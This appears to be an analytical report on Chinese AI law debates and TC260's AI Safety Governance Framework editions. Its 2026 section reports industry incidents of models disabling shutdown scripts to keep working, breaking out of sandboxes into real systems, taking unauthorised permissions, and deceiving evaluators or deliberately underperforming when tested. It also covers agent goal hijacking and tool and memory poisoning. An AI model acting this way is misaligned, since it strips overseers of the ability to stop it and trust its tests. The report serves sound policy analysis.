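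Concordia AI returned to "expert draft AI Laws" in Brief #30 on 15 October 2026, about two weeks after Zhejiang University released its draft. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the drafters cut it from 174 articles to 99 over nearly six months. The scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it protects users while answering companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Acting on those complaints could mean a lighter registration process.

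Version 2.0 followed on 7 November and deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Yang (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, illustrates the problems it addresses with ordinary consumer disputes, which are very different from Zhou's worries about superintelligence. In one example, an agent orders the wrong takeaway meal and someone has to pay for it. In another, an agent tries to work across several apps, but one platform refuses it access even though the user has agreed.

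### One law or many

Zhou has made the fullest case for a single law. He argues that China's existing rules are a patchwork of broad principles, industry rules and low-ranking regulations, which leaves agencies unsure who is in charge and weakens enforcement. He thinks AI's risks are systemic, so he opposes developing it first and regulating it later. He also believes a country with a comprehensive law will have more influence over global rules. He proposes giving the State Council the power to halt dangerous AI, with strict criteria for using it to prevent abuse.

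Some companies have a different reason to want one law. The *Science* paper argued for harmonising and simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a consolidated statute. Supporting a comprehensive law therefore does not necessarily mean supporting tougher regulation.

The case for narrow rules rests on how varied AI is and how fast it changes. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, who also works at CASS, argues that a law covering every industry would end up stating only general principles. He wants lawmakers to build up experience through court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes, and to delay a national law until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules are working. Two state media articles in April 2026 were blunter. One argued that conditions were "not ripe" for unified legislation, and the other called a systematic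 law "not advisable" because it would be too rigid.

The cities are already running the trials that Zhi wants. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Outlook* (瞭望), presents local AI legislation as exploratory work toward more forward-looking safety regulation.

The two camps disagree mostly about when to pass a comprehensive law. Zhi expects one eventually, and Zhang drafted one before defending the government's step-by-step approach. The timing matters a good deal for frontier risks because Zhi's method depends on learning from practice, which could mean waiting for a catastrophic failure to happen.

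### What the government has done so far

In late 2025, Concordia concluded in AI Safety in China that China's broader strategy was "embedding AI provisions into existing legislation rather than passing a new, standalone AI law".

The revision of the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 is good evidence for that view. Lawmakers added Article 20 on AI, under which the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia found no new duties for developers in the article because it is in the chapter on what the state does to promote cybersecurity. Zhi values it more highly, telling *Legal Daily* that it gives trustworthy and controllable AI a solid legal basis. Both can be right, since regulators can cite the article when they write future rules.

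The rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction, fit Concordia's view even better. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. The final version came about four months after the draft, while the national law still had no official draft after nearly three years.

The agencies also relaxed requirements that industry would have found difficult. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. At the same time, the agencies banned virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and required parental consent for users under 14. Concordia said it had expected the concessions. The rules are binding and address a specific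 harm, as supporters of narrow legislation recommend, but they have little to do with frontier risks.

The government has mostly kept to softer measures for agents. When the agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, cybersecurity authorities issued several separate warnings. TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for 2026 and then published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Concordia saw a shift towards a more systematic approach. That fairly describes TC260's work, although the same newsletter issue announced that Concordia had joined the committee's AI safety working group. None of the proposed standards would be binding until a regulator relied on it.

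On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised binding measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The measures cover research that the Interim Measures exempt, though Concordia cautioned that the effect would depend on details still to come.

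### A comprehensive law returns to the agenda

Official wording changed again in 2026, in favour of a single law. In its annual plan, published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The NPC Standing Committee was more cautious, asking the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review depending on circumstances. On 31 July the spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

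Another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, gave more detail on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and on narrower laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang's promise also covered safety standards and ethics rules for the whole life of an AI system.

Wang's remarks carry limited weight. Wang is a deputy department director at a planning agency that does not pass laws, and gave no date or draft text. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), a report on the same press conference, covers smart factories and pilot bases but does not mention legislation. The NPC Standing Committee finished its session three days later. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica,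 and the ratification of an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

Still, it matters that the State Council and two NDRC officials all promised within six months to speed up a comprehensive law, after a year in which the plans did not name one. Concordia's 2025 judgement accurately described what China had done up to then, and the companion rules supported it. As a forecast, it now looks too narrow, because the government says it wants both a comprehensive law and narrow rules.

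A law of this kind might change little for frontier safety. In a *Legal Daily* interview, excerpted in English in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi said that algorithm registration and security assessments should eventually move from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. That would make them harder to ignore, but if legislators copied today's system into a statute, the assessments would still mostly cover content, and models never offered to the public would still be exempt.

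## TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and related standards

TC260's technical documents already determine what Chinese regulators test chatbots for, so a requirement to test for frontier risks would probably appear there before in a law. The committee's broadest account of AI risks is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024.

The Framework is a guide, not a law or a formal national standard, and the CAC can't fine a company for ignoring it. But the CAC directs the drafting. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of the third edition, lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters. In a television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said he expects regulators to use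 the new edition as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

### Version 1.0 and Concordia's verdict

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, released on 9 September 2024, lists 26 risks in two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, its data, and the systems it runs on. Application risks come from how people use the technology, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cognitive risks include personalised feeds that narrow what people see and fake news used for "cognitive warfare". The framework also counts foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply as an inherent safety risk, which shows how much the word *anquan* can cover.

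After the risks come technical countermeasures, then policies for government and industry, then guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

That autumn, Concordia AI credited TC260 with substantial treatment of frontier risks, since the framework's list of risks included misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and AI becoming uncontrollable. But it found that the framework's technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks".

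Concordia's criticism is a little harsh about weapons. TC260 addressed that risk directly by telling developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training sets, and by calling for tracing how customers use AI systems so that nobody builds such weapons with them. The criticism fits cyberattacks better, and loss of control best. The two technical measures under cyberspace risks protect the AI model from tampering and stop it from leaking sensitive data, but they don't protect the victims of attacks carried out with AI.

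### Loss of control in 2024: the last item on the list

Version 1.0 lists loss of control last of its 26 risks. TC260 wrote that AI might "in the future" acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It classed this as an ethical risk, together with discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children.

The technical measures for ethical risks are better suited to those neighbouring risks. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors with emergency controls, which might help with a runaway system but would be equally useful in an ordinary breakdown.

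TC260 gave its clearest instruction about human control to users in those sensitive sectors, such as power companies, who were supposed to make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control". It told developers, more vaguely, to create alignment algorithms that keep "value and ethical risks" controllable.

In version 1.0, TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold". This could have mattered more than any of these measures, because it could cover powerful models that a company never offers to the public, which the Interim Measures exempt. But TC260 did not specify the threshold, and the CAC's registration process still depends on whether a service is public.

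### 2025: an off switch

The second edition, from mid-September 2025, added a third class, derivative risks, which are AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs and ethical problems. Sheehan and Singer, the Carnegie researchers, found that it discussed catastrophic risks much more fully than version 1.0 did. They also found in it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, including the worry that criminals could use them to train "malicious models".

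TC260 now proposed a measure designed specifically for loss of control, "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first among its principles and called for humans to keep the final say at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official-style explainer of the edition, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

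An off switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time and the system does not interfere with the switch. The principle, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, also does not specify whether the developer, the company deploying the model or its customer has to build the control system.

TC260 expanded its warning about weapons without improving the countermeasure. It wrote that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The countermeasure Sheehan and Singer cite is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which TC260 had recommended in almost the same words a year earlier. Filtering the training data would not stop a model from looking up the same information later.

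### 2026: a defect in today's models

By the third edition, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 was describing loss of control partly as something that had begun to happen. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help improve themselves and progress speeds up. It asks for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human foresight and control.

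The bigger change is that TC260's list of risks now includes behaviour that departs from expectations, which it groups with hallucination under the inherent flaws of models. TC260 warns that, to complete a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of their isolated environments and into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and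 to trust safety tests. These examples are far more concrete than the first edition's talk of self-aware machines, and engineers could test for them.

TC260 also still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, so it treats the problem both as a defect in current models and as a longer-term danger to society. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. TC260 uses the same two labels (its English contents page calls derivative risks "secondary safety risks"), so Xi's speechwriters may just have borrowed the committee's categories. If so, his wording is weak evidence of whether he worries about flaws in the models, because loss of control now falls under both categories.

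TC260 seems to have borrowed from Xi's statements in turn. It added a fifth governing principle, on preventing loss of control, which calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This system closely follows the mechanisms Xi requested at the April 2025 Politburo session. The principle's aim of keeping AI always under human control also appears in his Shanghai speech.

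Only the state can do some of this, such as writing laws. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by China's national radio broadcaster, sets out the general division of labour. Government departments are to improve rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation. Companies carry the main responsibility and are to build safety into every step from a product's design to its retirement. This allocation is still advisory, but it is better than the 2024 one, at least for loss of control, because the developer is usually the only party able to change how a model behaves.

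In November 2025, the industry ministry's think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. That ranking is also hard to reconcile with TC260's third edition, which ten months later cited models that had resisted shutdown and broken into real systems. These incidents weaken the case for postponing work on loss of control, because the smaller failures have come first and regulators could learn from them. They do not show that a catastrophe is close, however, and the think tank was writing about artificial general intelligence, not today's models.

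### Agents and risk grades

Wen said in an interview that TC260 paid so much attention to agents because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The agent risk management framework, an appendix to the third edition, takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages.

In the main list, TC260 sorts agent risks into four kinds: excessive permissions or stolen credentials, misunderstood user intent or hijacked goals, tools that an attacker has poisoned, and memory that someone has corrupted. Most of these are familiar security problems in a new setting, caused by an attacker or a careless administrator.

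In a separate entry on cyberattacks, TC260 goes further, warning that an agent with a legitimate task could form the intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack by itself, in severe cases causing widespread incidents without warning. This scenario requires no malicious user and combines two frontier risks that Concordia usually tracks separately, cyber misuse and loss of control.

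To identify which systems deserve the most scrutiny, TC260 introduced risk grading in 2025, based on a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. It kept these factors in 2026, with an appendix on grading principles and a general rule that countermeasures should match the grade. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 version "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that the drafters wanted each sector's regulator to adapt it. The level of intelligence matters most for frontier risks. A very capable model that only its developer uses would score low on how widely it is used, and perhaps on what it is used for, so it would get a high grade only if intelligence counted heavily.

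The usefulness of the grades also depends on the quality of the tests used to assign them. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system combining companies' self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Both work for organisations that helped draft the third edition. If China still lacks routine tests of safeguards, it is presumably further from having tests that can detect when a model is hiding its abilities.

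### Written for Beijing or for Washington?

Gabriel Wagner covered the framework's third edition in Concordia AI's Brief #29 on 23 September 2026. Under the headline "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump", Concordia presented the document to foreign readers as a clue to China's position before a summit. The issue also covered the AI talks between China and the US.

Sheehan and Singer had judged the first edition to be mainly for domestic use. They pointed out that it came out at the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, a thoroughly domestic event, when China could have saved it for the UN General Assembly a week later. They also argued that it had already led to Chinese standards. They acknowledged, however, that TC260 published it in English as well as Chinese and tied it to China's global governance initiative.

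TC260 released the third edition at the same domestic event, but this time wrote more for foreign readers. The new edition promotes the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for joint work and proposes studying shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. Wagner's and Carnegie's readings are compatible, because a document Chinese regulators intend to use at home is better evidence of what China might agree to abroad than one written for show.

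The Framework is weaker evidence of a settled position. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cited the second edition as a sign that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda before Anthropic released its Mythos model, but thought that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". The Framework's long list of risks suits an undecided government, since TC260 can add a risk without anyone deciding how much it matters.

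### From the Framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn the Framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States had with its own voluntary guide. TC260 has produced many follow-up documents, but they differ in status.

| Document | Date | Status | Are frontier risks explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System 1.0 | January 2025 | Draft plan | Yes, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks |
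| National standard on generative AI services | April 2025 | Finished standard, formally voluntary | No; it deals with current harms |
| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Practice guide | No |
| 2026 work plan | 2026 | Plan | Agent safety is one of six priorities |
| Agent safety report | Spring 2026 | Research report proposing standards | Only by implication |

The January 2025 plan came four months after the framework's first edition and laid out the standards needed to implement it. AI Safety in China (2025) put "frontier risks in technical standards plans" in the headline of its next issue. The national standards TC260 finished that spring were disappointing by comparison because, as Concordia AI reported, they covered only current harms.

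Carnegie cites the standards for labelling AI-generated content, which TC260 completed within months of the January plan, as an example of rapid progress, but the work was plainly under way before the plan. China already had a watermarking standard in 2023, and the CAC published its draft labelling rules five days after the first edition of the Framework came out. Labelling also serves the state's existing interest in controlling information. The standards show that TC260 can move fast when the CAC wants something, but they are weak evidence of how quickly it would write a test for loss of control.

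On 22 September 2025, five months after Xi asked for AI emergency response measures at a Politburo meeting, TC260 responded with guidelines for classifying, grading and handling AI security incidents. AI Safety in China found that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. An organisation could presumably adapt the procedure to an agent that has escaped its controls, but stopping a system that copies itself or hides its actions requires different preparations from restoring a service after a data leak.

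Ten days after the second edition appeared, TC260 also invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. Such an invitation comes very early in the standard-setting process, and the third edition's grading appendix does not make the grades compulsory.

Geopolitechs described the CAC as relying on the Framework instead of new binding law, which was a good description in 2025. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, so it is willing to legislate on a specific harm once it has decided what it wants companies to do. Its reliance on the Framework for loss of control suggests that it has not yet decided what it wants companies to do about that risk, though it could also mean that it would rather not burden Chinese developers while they are catching up with American ones.

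Work on AI agents is the most likely to lead from the Framework to a standard that covers frontier risks. Agents are a priority in TC260's 2026 work plan, and Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety working group, is at least familiar with frontier risks through his laboratory's work with Concordia. Concordia is also a member of the group, so it can follow the drafting more closely but has a stake in the result.

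TC260's spring report on agents traces threats through an agent's four basic abilities: perceiving, planning, remembering and acting. The third edition's list of agent risks, published a few months later, also covers planning, memory and action, so the report may well have influenced it. The report proposes eight standards. According to AI Safety in China, six of them are priorities for the next one to two years, including standards on testing agents, connecting them and having several work together. A basic security framework for agents is first on the list, and Concordia expects it to be published first.

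A standard based on that report alone would probably require limits on an agent's permissions and a way for people to intervene, both of which would help with loss of control. The standard would also need to draw on the behaviour described in the third edition's box to require developers to test whether an agent disables its own shutdown script or performs differently when it detects that someone is watching.
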